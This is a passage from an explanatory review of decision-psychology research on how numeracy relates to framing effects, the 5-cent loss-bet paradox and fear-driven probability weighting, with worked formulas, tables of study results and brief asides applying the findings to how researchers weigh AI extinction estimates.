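Reyna and colleagues explain both results with fuzzy-trace theory, in which people store information about a choice in several forms at once. One form, called verbatim, contains the exact details, such as 200 people, a one-third chance or an average of 200 saved. Another, called gist, is the simple meaning. It can be a comparison, such as more money versus less, or a cruder distinction, such as some versus none.

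When the problem is about lives saved, the gist of the sure programme is that some people live, and the gist of the gamble is that either some live or none do. Saving some is better than saving none, so the sure programme looks better. When the problem is about deaths, some people die under the sure programme, and either some or none die under the gamble. Having no deaths is better than having some, so the gamble looks better. The exact numbers don't favour either programme because both have the same average outcome.

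The same reasoning fits the Allais paradox. People see the first choice as one between some money and a gamble that pays some money or none, which favours the certain million. When both options might pay nothing, that contrast disappears, and people notice that $5 million is much more than $1 million while 10% is close to 11%. Exact calculation still has some influence. More people took the Allais gamble over a certain million than took the gamble in the gain-framed problems. The theory would predict this because only the Allais gamble had a higher expected value than the sure option.

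A better test is to remove the "none" outcome, the two-thirds chance that nobody is saved, from the description. This does not change the expected value, since that outcome contributes zero. According to Reyna and colleagues, people in earlier experiments who read these shortened gambles were often indifferent between the two options. This is hard to explain if people simply value gains and losses differently.

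On this account, experts show framing effects because they rely more on gist as they gain experience. They look for what matters in a problem and ignore the details, which usually works well. Reyna and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which intelligence agents showed larger biases than college students. Peters and Levin, by contrast, think numerate people are distinctive because they take in more of the numerical detail. Both views may be partly right. A person might understand every number in the disease problem and see that both programmes have the same expected death toll. They might then reject the risky programme when the problem is worded in terms of survival, because it could save none, but choose it when the problem is worded in terms of death, because it offers a chance that none die.

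### Paradoxes that grow with numeracy

Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, tested a wider set of problems on about 1,800 people. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known alternative to expected utility theory. It includes probability weighting, the idea that people don't weigh stated chances in proportion to their size and usually give small chances extra weight. According to the theory, people also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and feel the two differently. Kahneman and Tversky supported it with nine paradoxes.

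Several of these resemble the Allais paradox. For example, a person might prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so the switch violates expected utility theory.

Among the 346 participants who answered all the problems, these paradoxes became more common as numeracy rose. People who answered none of the four Berlin Numeracy Test questions correctly showed an average of 38% of the six paradoxes involving probability weighting. Those with one, two or three correct answers showed 47%, 51% and 52%, and those with all four showed 73%. Only eight people were in the top group, so the last figure is very uncertain, but Millroth and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate sample of 199. In that sample, the least numerate group showed an average of 2.4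 out of nine paradoxes, and the most numerate group showed 4.8.

The less numerate often chose whichever option had the smallest chance of the worst outcome. Someone who follows that rule takes the certain $3,000 and then the 25% chance of $3,000. These choices are consistent, but they don't show better reasoning, because the rule ignores the difference between the prizes and would lead the person to turn down many good gambles.

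The three paradoxes about gains and losses were not more common among more numerate participants. In one, which is close to the disease problem, participants imagine that they have received $1,000 and can either gain another $500 for certain or take an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the other version, they have received $2,000 and can either lose $500 for certain or take an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. About a quarter of participants switched in the expected direction, with no trend by numeracy. So numeracy neither reduced the framing effect here nor increased it, and the evidence that numeracy increases framing effects comes mostly from the jobs survey.

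### Might it be reasonable to react to a frame?

All this assumes that the two versions of a problem mean the same thing. Reyna and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars disagree, because people draw inferences from wording. A politician who talks about the jobs a deal will preserve may be hinting that the deal is good, and listeners are often right to take the hint. Readers might also take "200 people saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people die" to mean at least 400. The sure programme would then be better in the version about lives saved than in the version about deaths, and a numerate person who chose differently in the two versions would not be making a mistake.

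The instructions in the experiment with accountants guarded against the second possibility by stating that all numbers were exact, so "$10 for sure" could not mean $9 or $11. Reyna and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who understood that the two versions were equivalent still showed framing effects.

*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* found that incomplete descriptions explain part of the framing effect. DeKay (2026) replicated and extended that work in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, but found that framing effects remained when both options had full descriptions of the same kind.

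Hints from a speaker are harder to rule out as an explanation, since even an exact and complete description can suggest what its author thinks. But such hints cannot explain the Allais paradox, because both of its problems are about gains and neither wording favours an option. Someone defending the accountants would have to argue that certainty has a special value that expected utility theory leaves out, which is a respectable position about what people should want rather than what they can infer from a description.

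### Which kind of framing does numeracy help with?

The evidence that numeracy helps is much stronger for attribute framing than for risky-choice framing. In attribute framing, people can work out the omitted figure by subtraction. In the disease problem, someone can do every calculation correctly and still have no numerical reason to prefer either programme, so the wording can still influence the choice. Numeracy is more useful when one option is better on average. *Attentional dynamics of evidence accumulation* reports an experiment with 80 people in which more numerate participants chose the option with the higher expected value more often.

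An extinction estimate is a single quantity, so a numerate researcher who reads about a 10% chance of extinction can easily see it as a 90% chance of survival. Such rewording should have relatively little effect on how the researcher judges the figure. Deciding what to do about the risk is more like the disease problem. Slowing AI development might mean giving up some benefits for certain, while continuing might bring all of them or end in catastrophe. The accountants' choices suggest that numerate people's preferences could depend on whether they think about what they would save or what they would lose.

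## Why do comparisons between numbers stir feelings in numerate people?

People rate a bet with a 7/36 chance of winning $9 as more attractive if they otherwise lose 5¢ than if they otherwise win nothing, even though the loss makes the bet slightly worse. In the 2006 experiments and the larger replication, mainly numerate people showed this effect. The usual explanation is that they compare the $9 with the 5¢, and the comparison makes them feel better about the $9. The evidence that they compare the numbers is stronger than the evidence that a feeling then raises their ratings.

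### How could losing five cents make $9 more appealing?

Bateman, Dent and colleagues (2007) explain the effect in *The Affect Heuristic and the Attractiveness of Simple Gambles* using psychologist Christopher Hsee's idea of evaluability. Evaluability is how easily a person can turn a piece of information into a definite sense of good or bad. Even important information has little influence on a judgment if it is hard to evaluate.

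Hsee asked people to imagine buying a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both were willing to pay far more for the one with 20,000 entries. But when separate groups each saw only one dictionary, the group that saw the undamaged one offered more. Everyone knows that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary.

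Bateman and colleagues argue that $9 means little without a context, even though money may seem easier to judge than dictionary entries. A waiter would be pleased with a $9 tip on a $30 bill, and an employee might be annoyed by a $9 rise on a monthly salary of $2,000. A $9 prize in an unfamiliar bet is harder to judge than a 7/36 chance of winning, which is plainly poor.

A pilot study supports this. Each of 297 students rated one of 16 bets, which combined four chances of winning with four prizes. Raising the chance from 7/36 to 28/36 raised the average rating from 6.4 to 14.0. Raising the prize from $3 to $12 raised it only from 9.4 to 10.8, although both changes quadruple the bet's expected value.

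On this account, someone who sees the $9 alone has no clear feeling about it, so their rating mostly reflects the poor chance of winning. Someone who also sees the 5¢ loss notices that the prize is 180 times the possible loss. The $9 now feels clearly good, so it counts for more in the overall judgment and the rating goes up.

### What happens when the bet changes?

Bateman and colleagues tried several versions of the bet with students in Oregon, Britain and New York State. The chance of winning the prize was 7/36 in every version. The British students saw the amounts in pounds and pence. The table shows the average ratings when each person saw only one bet.

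| Bet | Average value | Oregon | Britain | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $9, otherwise nothing | $1.75 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Win $9, otherwise lose 5¢ | $1.71 | 14.9 | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| Win $9, otherwise lose 25¢ | $1.55 | 11.7 | 12.6 | – |
| Win $9, otherwise win 5¢ | $1.79 | – | – | 11.4 |
| Win $90, otherwise nothing | $17.50 | – | – | 10.5 |

A 5¢ gain raised ratings almost as much as a 5¢ loss, so the effect does not depend on the excitement of risking money. Ratings were lower with a 25¢ loss than with a 5¢ loss, as the theory predicts, since $9 is only 36 times as large as 25¢, but in both countries the difference could have been due to chance. The bet with the 25¢ loss was still rated higher than the bet with no loss. The students in New York also rated the $90 bet slightly below the $9 bet with a 5¢ loss, although the $90 bet was worth about ten times as much.

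When 44 British students saw the two main bets side by side, the effect reversed. They rated the bet without the loss 13.1 on average and the bet with the loss 9.8. Like the dictionary buyers, the students saw which option was better when they could compare the two. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply enjoy the risk of a small loss.

The effect also appeared when students showed how attractive the bet was by drawing a larger or smaller circle instead of using the 20-point scale. It appeared in some choices too. When the alternative was $2 for certain, 33% of students chose the bet without the loss and 61% chose the bet with it. Adults in Scotland showed a similar pattern with £2, but the loss made no clear difference in either country when the certain amount was twice as large. In another study, participants rated the bets among other items, such as a box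 of chocolates, knowing that they might really receive an item or play a bet. Each bet's ratings were almost the same as when the bet was imaginary.

### Did people feel better about the $9?

In the first of two experiments testing this part of the explanation, Bateman and colleagues asked 67 students to rate one of the bets, then estimate how many people out of 100 would like or dislike its chance of winning and its payoffs. The students thought people would feel about the same towards the 7/36 chance in either bet, but would like the payoffs much more when these included the 5¢ loss. Ratings of the bet without the loss correlated with estimated liking for the chance of winning (.52), while ratings of the bet with the loss correlated with estimated liking for the payoffs (.60). This difference fits the idea that the 5¢ loss gives the prize more weight. However, the students were guessing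 at other people's feelings, which may differ from their own.

In the second experiment, 285 students rated how good or bad the $9 felt, from −4 to +4. The share who gave it a 3 or 4 was 9% when the alternative was winning nothing and 44% when it was losing 5¢. The students rated losing 5¢ slightly more favourably than winning 5¢, though this difference could be due to chance. Bateman and colleagues suggest that, beside a possible $9, 5¢ is a "good" loss but a disappointing gain. As in the 2006 study, though, people reported these feelings only after rating the bet.

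### Accountants, actuaries and two online samples

The 5¢ might have swayed the students in these experiments because they had little experience with money and risk. In *The loss‐bet paradox*, Peters and colleagues tested this explanation with two groups of professionals.

The first group was 58 certified public accountants at a training conference, who averaged 32.5 years in the job and 11.2 out of 14 on a numeracy test. Those who saw the bet without the loss rated it 7.4 on average, and those who saw it with the loss rated it 10.5. The 3.1-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054). The difference was 5.5 points among the Oregon students in the table and between 3.5 and 4 among the British and New York students. Experience apparently did not remove the effect, but the sample was too small to tell whether experience reduced it or whether the effect was larger among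 the more numerate accountants.

The second group was 80 actuaries at a meeting of the Society of Actuaries, who had an average of 16.6 years' experience. Actuaries calculate the financial consequences of risk for insurers and pension plans, so bets like these are close to their daily work. They too rated the bet with the loss as more attractive, and they felt better about the $9 when it came with the loss. Peters and colleagues did not test their numeracy but reasonably assumed it was high.

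Some actuaries wrote notes on their questionnaires. Among those who saw the bet with the loss, 27% wrote down numbers, often as part of an unfinished calculation of the bet's average value, compared with 10% of those who saw no loss. None of the actuaries who saw the loss asked what the bet would cost to play, while 10% of the others did. Peters and colleagues think the second group was looking for a number to compare with the $9.

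The notes also suggest a simpler explanation, that a person who reads about a chance to win $9 for nothing may suspect a catch. The 5¢ loss looks like the price of playing and reassures them that the bet is almost free. But 10% of half the sample is only about four people, so the notes are weak evidence at most.

### Can people make the comparison when asked?

The third study in *The loss‐bet paradox* had 605 online participants and six versions of the task. Two versions used the original bets. The other four all included the 5¢ loss. One printed the $9 in larger type, one printed the 5¢ in larger type, one put the loss before the win, and one told participants to think about the question "How much bigger is the $9 win than the 5¢ loss?"

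Making the amounts more noticeable did not produce the effect in less numerate people, but instructing participants to compare the amounts raised ratings among both the more and the less numerate. So less numerate people can make the comparison but tend not to do so unprompted. The increase among more numerate people suggests that some of them had not been making it either. One weakness is that the question implies that the win is much bigger than the loss, which participants may have taken as a hint that the bet was good.

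Participants then wrote down what they had been thinking about, and two people coded the answers. More numerate and less numerate participants mentioned the chances of winning and losing about equally often. The more numerate participants were more likely to mention the amounts of money and calculations, and about twice as likely to mention comparing the $9 with the 5¢. But few people in either group mentioned that comparison, so most of the evidence for it comes from the effect of the instruction.

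People who mentioned more comparisons and calculations in their answers gave the bet higher ratings, but those who more often mentioned that some part of the bet was good or bad did not. One might expect the opposite if feelings about the $9 raise ratings. Still, people may have feelings that they don't think to write down, and Peters and colleagues accept that a calculation could produce an impression that their coding missed.

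In the fourth study, with 458 people, Peters and colleagues tried to weaken the effect by having half the participants imagine what they would do with their $9 before rating the bet. They expected numerate people to compare the $9 with something like the price of lunch, which would make it seem less impressive than it does beside 5¢.

The instruction did not reduce the bets effect. Averaged over both bets, numerate participants' ratings were 8.9 with the instruction and 9.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the less numerate, the instruction may have raised ratings a little, from 7.1 to 8.5. Peters and colleagues conclude that numerate people have a persistent habit of comparing the numbers in front of them. But imagining a purchase may not make people think about prices, in which case the instruction was unlikely to interfere with the comparison.

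### Could the rating scale explain the effect?

McKenzie and Sher propose an explanation in *Gamble evaluation and evoked reference sets* that doesn't require any change in feeling. A person who rates a bet from 0 to 20 has to decide what kind of bet would deserve a 20. If the bet mentions only wins, they are likely to think of other bets that offer only wins, and a modest chance of $9 is ordinary among those. If it mentions a loss, they are likely to think of bets on which they could lose money, and few of those risk as little as 5¢. In the same way, people might call a woman of 5 feet 7 inches "somewhat tall" and a man of the same height "somewhat short" while agreeing on both heights.

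The effect of wording a zero outcome differently gives some support to this account. McKenzie and Sher asked 308 students to rate one of three bets with the same chance of winning $9. The average rating was 8.1 when the other outcome was "win $0.00", 10.9 when it was "lose $0.05" and 14.1 when it was "lose $0.00". The "win $0.00" and "lose $0.00" bets are identical, and neither includes a non-zero amount to compare with the $9. Bateman and colleagues had found a similar difference and attributed it to the more positive tone of "lose nothing", but this requires a second explanation in addition to evaluability.

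McKenzie and Sher then changed the $9 win into a $9 loss. If a 5¢ loss makes people feel more clearly how large $9 is, adding it should make this bet seem worse. Instead, the average rating rose from −6.5 to −2.4 on a scale from −10 to 10, which is the hardest result for the evaluability account to explain.

In another experiment, students rated a bet, then made up one that deserved a very low rating and one that deserved a very high rating. Of those who had read "lose $0.00", 86% included a possible loss in at least one of their examples, compared with 49% of those who had read "win $0.00". The wording had changed which bets they thought the scale covered.

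If the 5¢ loss made the bet feel more valuable, people might also pay more to play it. In an experiment with 280 students, adding the loss raised the average rating from 8.5 to 11.4. On average, students would pay at most $2.90 without the loss and $3.25 with it, a difference well within the range of chance. After McKenzie and Sher excluded five people who offered more than the $9 prize, the averages were $2.80 and $2.84. This fits their account but does not rule out the other one, because Bateman and colleagues had also expected little effect on prices. They reasoned that people pricing either bet probably start from $9 and adjust downwards.

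Choices between the bet and a certain amount are more informative because they involve no rating scale, but the results are mixed. Bateman and colleagues found clear effects when the certain amount was $2 or £2. McKenzie and Sher found no significant effect of the 5¢ loss in three experiments with a certain $2, but did find one in an experiment with $3. The loss probably makes the bet somewhat more appealing, though by less than the ratings suggest.

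The rating-scale explanation also has gaps. People rated a bet that pays either $9 or 5¢ much higher than the original bet, even though both involve only wins. McKenzie and Sher also did not compare more and less numerate people, so their experiments do not explain why numerate people usually show a larger effect. Perhaps numerate people think harder about what the scale covers, but that would need testing.

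Their argument also applies to the ratings of feeling. A student asked to rate how good $9 is, from −4 to +4, must decide what counts as a 4, and may decide differently after reading about a loss. The jump from 9% to 44% in high scores for the $9 could therefore partly reflect a change in how students used the scale.

### Is it feeling or a habit of calculating?

There is reasonable evidence that numerate people habitually work with numbers. In *Reflections on Innumeracy in the Wild*, Peters describes inclinations that highly numerate people carry from the classroom into daily life, such as paying more attention to numbers and doing more complex calculations. The written reasons fit this description. The instruction to compare the $9 with the 5¢ provides stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to receive it.

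The habit may also affect how people see their own incomes. Peters and colleagues report that in a survey of 5,525 American adults, numerate people with low incomes were less satisfied than less numerate people with similar incomes. Among people with high incomes, the numerate were more satisfied. One would expect this if numerate people compare their pay with other people's more often. But nobody observed them making these comparisons, and a survey at one point in time cannot show what causes satisfaction.

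The evidence about feeling is mostly self-reported. The actuaries and the students in Bateman and colleagues' second experiment said the $9 felt better when it came with the loss. In the 2006 study, numerate people's more positive feelings about the $9 statistically accounted for part of the effect. These are correlations between two answers from the same person. None of these experiments changed how people felt about the $9 while keeping the rest of the bet the same.

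Calculation could also raise ratings without involving feeling. Either bet is free to play and worth about $1.70 on average, so a person who works this out has a good reason to rate it highly. If the 5¢ loss prompts more people to calculate, as the actuaries' notes suggest, the bet with the loss would get higher ratings even though its average value is slightly lower.

Peters and colleagues favour an account in which thinking and feeling influence each other. People who think more about numbers are more prone to the bets effect. Many popular theories imply the opposite, because in them intuition supplies a quick answer and slower thinking sometimes corrects it. If comparing the numbers produces a feeling that then influences the rating, more thinking can lead to a worse judgment. The experiments are compatible with this account, but they support its first step, the comparison, better than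 its second.

Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people rely more on the gist of a problem as they gain experience, and it also allows for experts doing worse. On that theory, numerate people might grasp that $9 is large next to 5¢ without deliberate calculation. Peters and colleagues think this explanation fits less well with the calculations people described and with the higher ratings less numerate people gave once they were told to compare.

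### Does a precise figure feel stronger than a vague one?

The bet experiments do not answer this question, because the $9 is equally precise in every version and only the number beside it changes. The 2006 jelly bean study comes a little closer, since numerate people had a clearer feeling about a 9% chance than less numerate people did. But a clear feeling isn't necessarily strong, and everyone in that study read the same precise figure.

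To test directly whether precision itself makes numbers more emotional for numerate people, researchers could describe the same risk to people of widely varying numeracy, telling some "10%", others "between 5% and 20%" and others "a small chance". They would then ask how strong and how clear each person's feelings were. If precision does have this effect, the difference between "10%" and the vaguer descriptions should be larger for numerate people than for others.

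Precise figures can also stir little or no feeling. Bateman and colleagues point to evidence that this often happens with the numbers of people killed in mass murders and genocides. An exact death toll is hard to evaluate for much the same reason as the number of entries in a dictionary.

According to Bocconi University, Ilke Aydogan, Loïc Berger and a colleague tested 84 actuaries at a conference in Berlin and 125 social science students for ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid bets with unknown odds in favour of bets with known ones. The actuaries avoided unknown odds exactly as much as the students did. If exact probabilities especially appealed to people who work with them, the actuaries would probably have avoided unknown odds more. However, the experiment measured preferences, and a person can prefer known odds without feeling strongly about them.

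Comparisons between probabilities may also work differently from comparisons between sums of money. Peters and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which women estimated their own chance of getting breast cancer, often far too high. When they then saw a figure for their actual risk, they felt relieved, and more and less numerate women reacted similarly. Peters and colleagues think the most likely reason for this similarity is that all the women badly wanted to understand their risk. Another possible reason is that probabilities are easier to evaluate than money. Both reasons could apply to extinction estimates. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 30% and reads that a colleague puts it at 5% might feel relieved, and so might someone much less numerate with the same starting guess.

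## Does numeracy weaken the effect of fear on how chances are weighed?

A 5% chance of losing €500 costs €25 on average, but many people would pay more than that to insure against it. If the chance were 95%, many would not pay as much as the average cost of €475. This pattern is called probability weighting, and fear seems to exaggerate it. Numerate people may be less affected by fear unrelated to the decision, but they do not seem less affected by fear of the loss itself, and in some experiments it affected them more than others.

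### How does the weighting formula work?

Many researchers use a formula that Pachur and Hertwig (2019), in *The weight of uncertain events*, credit to Goldstein and Einhorn. It converts a stated probability p into a decision weight w, which is the probability a person appears to act on:

w = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

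w / (1 − w) = δ × (p / (1 − p))^γ

The parameter γ measures sensitivity to changes in probability, and δ measures the overall elevation of the weights. When both equal 1, the weight equals the stated probability. If γ is below 1, small probabilities get more weight than their stated value and large ones get less. Raising δ increases the weight of every probability.

Suppose δ is 1 and γ is 0.5. A 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. Taking the square root gives odds of 1 to 3, so the weight is 25%. The same calculation gives a 90% chance a weight of 75%. An impossible event has a weight of zero, but a 1% chance has a weight of about 9%. Going from 0% to 1% therefore matters about as much to a person with these values of δ and γ as going from 40% to 60%.

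### Why might fear make people less sensitive to probability?

Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001) that the shape of the probability-weighting curve depends on how much feeling an outcome arouses. When the feeling is strong, people react mainly to whether the outcome is possible, and much less to whether its chance is 20% or 60%.

In one experiment, people said what they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock. *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks* (Heard and Rakow, 2022) gives the median answers. People would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, they would pay $7 and $10 at the same chances. Making the event 99 times as likely multiplied the median payment by 18 for the penalty and by only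 1.4 for the shock.

Another of the experiments has failed to replicate. Forty people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When either prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but 70% did when each had only a 1% chance. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one failed attempt to repeat this result. With 7,218 participants, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. That attempt did not include the electric shock.

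Another explanation of the shock result doesn't involve fear. *Valuing Money and Things* points out that people can easily combine a sum of money with a probability, but most other outcomes are not numbers. One per cent of $20 is 20 cents, but it is hard to say what one per cent of a shock amounts to.

Heard and Rakow found lower sensitivity in a different setting. They showed 85 psychology students graphs of how risk rises with exposure. The curves were identical, but some graphs were about smoking and lung cancer and others about speeding and car crashes. The students' risk ratings rose less between the lower and higher risk levels when the graph was about cancer, which people dread more. However, they rated cancer as riskier overall, so those ratings had less room to rise. Their earlier beliefs about cancer and crashes also predicted the difference, so beliefs may have mattered as well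 as feelings. In a second study with 100 people, the difference was larger when participants read a single written figure than when they saw a graph.

### Insuring a present from a grandfather

In *Feeling the numbers* (2014), Petrova, van der Pligt and Garcia-Retamero tested the role of numeracy. Participants imagined owning a camera worth €500 and said how much they would pay to insure it against loss or theft at each of nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. One group read a description like those in online shops. A second group read that the camera was a birthday present from their grandfather. A third read about the present and then wrote about how they would cope with losing it.

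The camera had the same market value in every version, so multiplying its value by the probability was no harder when it was a present than when it was an ordinary camera. This makes the experiment a better test of the effect of feeling than the comparison between a shock and a cash penalty.

People overweighted small chances more when the camera was a present, and their reported fear statistically accounted for the difference. The difference disappeared in the group that wrote about coping. That group's decisions reflected hope as well as fear and were closer to the expected loss, especially among the more numerate.

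*Numeracy and risk literacy* (Garcia-Retamero, Sobkow and colleagues, 2019), a review co-written by Petrova, reports that the present affected how more numerate people weighted probabilities. Numeracy therefore didn't remove the effect of fear about the loss itself. But more numerate people generally weighted probabilities more accurately, and their hope and fear varied more from one probability to another.

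These findings are compatible. Someone who feels distinctly more afraid at 50% than at 5% can use that difference to set a price, so their prices follow the probabilities fairly closely. But anything that changes those feelings, such as a story about a grandfather, can then change their prices too. Someone who feels much the same about every percentage has less feeling to guide their prices, and the story may make little difference to how they treat the numbers.

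People can pay more to insure a treasured object without weighting the chance of losing it differently. Fuławka and Traczyk (2014), in *Influence of negative affect on the shape of the probability weighting function*, describe an experiment by Hsee and Kunreuther in which two vases worth $200 each were shipped in one package. If one broke, so would the other, and people could insure only one. More than 60% paid $12 to insure the vase they loved instead of $10 to insure the other, although either policy paid out $200. Both vases had the same chance of breaking, so feeling must have changed the price in some other way. Petrova and colleagues asked for prices at nine probabilities, which let them separate this effect from a change in how people weighted the chance.

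Two larger experiments gave less consistent results. The first, reported in *What shapes the probability weighting function?* (Petrova, Traczyk and Garcia-Retamero, 2019), tested 467 people on numeracy and on how accurately they could match written numbers to the sizes they stand for. An emotional description had the expected effect only on people who were good at this matching. These people also had more varied emotional reactions to the different probabilities and weighted them more accurately, much like the numerate people in the 2014 study. Telling participants to concentrate on the probability reduced the distortion.

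In the second experiment, with 417 people, the emotional description had no effect, so its effect appeared in only one of the two experiments. Visual aids reduced the distortion in how people weighted probabilities, and so did stating both sides of a chance, as in "one person wins and 99 persons do not win".

### Unpleasant pictures before a decision

The grandfather's present is part of what the person stands to lose. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues also describe a 2016 experiment in which Traczyk and Fulawka tested feeling from a source unrelated to the possible loss. Participants said how much they would pay to insure an envelope containing a 500-zloty voucher, at the same nine probabilities. Before each decision, they looked for a target in a series of ten pictures, each shown for half a second. The non-target pictures were unpleasant for one group and neutral for the other.

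Traczyk and Fulawka fitted the weighting formula to the median prices. Sensitivity (γ) was 0.601 in the neutral group and 0.517 in the group that saw unpleasant pictures, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. Elevation (δ) was 0.983 and 0.967, with overlapping intervals. A 5% chance has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526, so the weights are:

neutral: 0.983 × 0.0526^0.601 ≈ 0.1675, and 0.1675 / 1.1675 ≈ 14.3%

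unpleasant: 0.967 × 0.0526^0.517 ≈ 0.2110, and 0.2110 / 1.2110 ≈ 17.4%

The same calculation for other chances shows how the pictures flattened the curve.

| Stated chance of loss | Weight after neutral pictures | Weight after unpleasant pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 49.2% |
| 95% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

If people value money in proportion to the amount, these weights imply they would pay about 72 zloty to insure against a 5% chance of loss after seeing neutral pictures, and 87 zloty after unpleasant ones. The average loss from that risk is 25 zloty, so most of the overpayment is present even after neutral pictures. The weight of a 95% chance went down after unpleasant pictures, so the pictures did not make people treat every risk as larger.

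These figures combine people of all levels of numeracy, but the effect of the pictures appeared only among the less numerate. Participants' feelings about the envelope predicted how much they distorted the probabilities only among those who answered at most one of the four Berlin Numeracy Test questions correctly. In Traczyk and Fulawka's analysis, the pictures affected prices by making people feel worse about the envelope, though the evidence for this only just reached statistical significance. Numerate people may be better at keeping an unrelated feeling out of the judgment.

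The earlier study by Fuławka and Traczyk had only 31 participants and found no difference in sensitivity. They repeatedly showed one envelope alongside unpleasant words and pictures and another alongside neutral ones, then asked participants to price insurance for each. Elevation was lower for the envelope with the unpleasant associations, as if people cared less about losing it. But the method barely changed how people felt about the envelopes, whose average ratings were 0.13 and 0.42 on a scale from −4 to 4.

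Studies of other moods are inconclusive. *Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices* reports that people whom music had made happier weighted probabilities more optimistically. But in experiments with more than 1,900 people, Alempaki and others found that recalling a good or bad experience had no systematic effect on willingness to take risks, although people who felt better did take more risks. This doesn't contradict the envelope result, because willingness to take risks differs from sensitivity to probability, but it is a reason to be cautious about small studies in which a brief change of mood alters decisions.

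### Does fear make numerate people look harder?

Fear may also affect how much people find out before they decide. In 2018, Traczyk and colleagues gave participants two boxes with unknown payoffs. Before choosing one, participants could open each box as often as they liked, seeing one randomly drawn payoff each time. In one of the nine problems, one box always paid 3, while the other paid 32 with a 10% chance and otherwise nothing. Someone who opens the second box six times has a 53% chance of never seeing the 32, which falls to 31% after eleven openings.

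In the first experiment, 118 people recalled either frightening or happy events from their lives before they began. They opened the boxes an average of about 13 times per problem, and about four more times for each standard deviation of numeracy. People who had recalled frightening events opened them about four fewer times than those who had recalled happy ones, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = .089). Traczyk and colleagues had expected the unrelated fear to affect mainly less numerate people, but found no sign of this. Because the comparison group recalled happy events, it is also unclear whether fear reduced the search or happiness increased it.

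The second experiment made the task itself frightening. Half of the 90 participants imagined having a lethal disease and choosing between two drugs, with payoffs in years of life gained or lost. The other half imagined running a company and choosing between two investments, with the same numbers as payoffs. The results imply about 22 more openings per problem for the drugs than for the investments among people one standard deviation above average in numeracy, and about four fewer among people one standard deviation below average.

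This fits the idea that numerate people make more use of relevant fear, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the interaction ran from 0.4 to 26.2 openings, and only 18 people answered three or four of the numeracy questions correctly. A few very persistent participants could have produced much of the difference.

Numerate people may also have searched more because a choice about survival seemed more important, whether or not it frightened them. A separate experiment with 139 people supports this possibility, since numerate participants didn't need to feel afraid to concentrate their effort on the choices that mattered more. In *Numerate decision makers don't use more effortful strategies unless it pays*, Traczyk, Sobkow and colleagues (2018) had participants choose between pairs of gambles. In some pairs, one gamble was worth five or six times as much as the other, and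 in others the two were worth nearly the same. People with higher objective numeracy chose the better gamble more often when the difference was large (a correlation of .30), but not when it was trivial (−.09).

Fear did not clearly lead to better decisions either. It did not make people choose the option with the higher expected value more often in either of the experiments with boxes. People who opened the boxes more did tend to choose the one that had paid more on average in their own draws. In the first experiment, people who had recalled frightening events made that choice less often than those who had recalled happy ones.

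### Can numerate people use one fear and ignore another?

Garcia-Retamero and colleagues conclude that numerate people draw more feeling from numbers that bear on a decision and are less influenced by feelings irrelevant to it. This is the best available summary of the experiments, and it fits the clearer feelings that numerate people reported about the jelly beans in 2006. The claim about relevant feelings has more support, from the 2014 camera experiment, one of the two 2019 experiments and the imprecise result about drugs. The claim about irrelevant feelings depends mostly on the envelope experiment, and the study with frightening memories did not support it. A small group of researchers who often work together carried out nearly all of these studies, so independent replications would be especially useful.

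Relevant feeling can help less numerate people too. In the doctoral thesis *The effect of numeracy and affect on adherence to rational choice principles*, Taylor (2011) found that less numerate people were more likely to ignore probabilities altogether. Happiness made people less likely to ignore them only when it came from the task itself. Numeracy did not account for the effect, and Taylor concluded that less numerate people can put more effort into probabilities when something motivates them.

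Researchers also disagree about whether numerate people weight probabilities more accurately. Millroth and colleagues found that the choice paradoxes usually attributed to probability weighting became more common as numeracy rose. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A person who names a price at each of nine probabilities can see that the price ought to rise with the probability, whereas someone choosing between two gambles may use a simple rule.

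Some evidence suggests that numerate people at least weigh chances more consistently. In *Consistency in probability processing as a function of affective context and numeracy*, Traczyk, Fulawka and colleagues (2021) had participants bet repeatedly on chances of gaining or losing, and measured how much each person's bets varied when the probability was the same. Bets varied more in emotional settings and less among numerate people. Participants who bet more consistently also earned more, whether or not their strategy was the best one. But consistent weighting can still be inaccurate, as when someone always treats 5% as 15%.

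### Using a chance and estimating one

Someone in the envelope experiment who paid 87 zloty to cover a stated risk of 5% would presumably still have said that the risk was 5%. The weight of 17.4% describes the payment, not a belief about how often people lose envelopes. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) allows for this difference, arguing that people's feelings about a risk can differ from their own assessment of it and can then drive what they do.

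The same gap could exist for extinction estimates. An AI researcher who puts the risk at 5% might support precautions better suited to a risk of 17%. The formula would then describe the researcher's support for precautions, while the estimate would still be 5%. Applying the formula in reverse to an estimate also makes no sense, because a researcher who says 17% did not necessarily start with 5% and inflate it.

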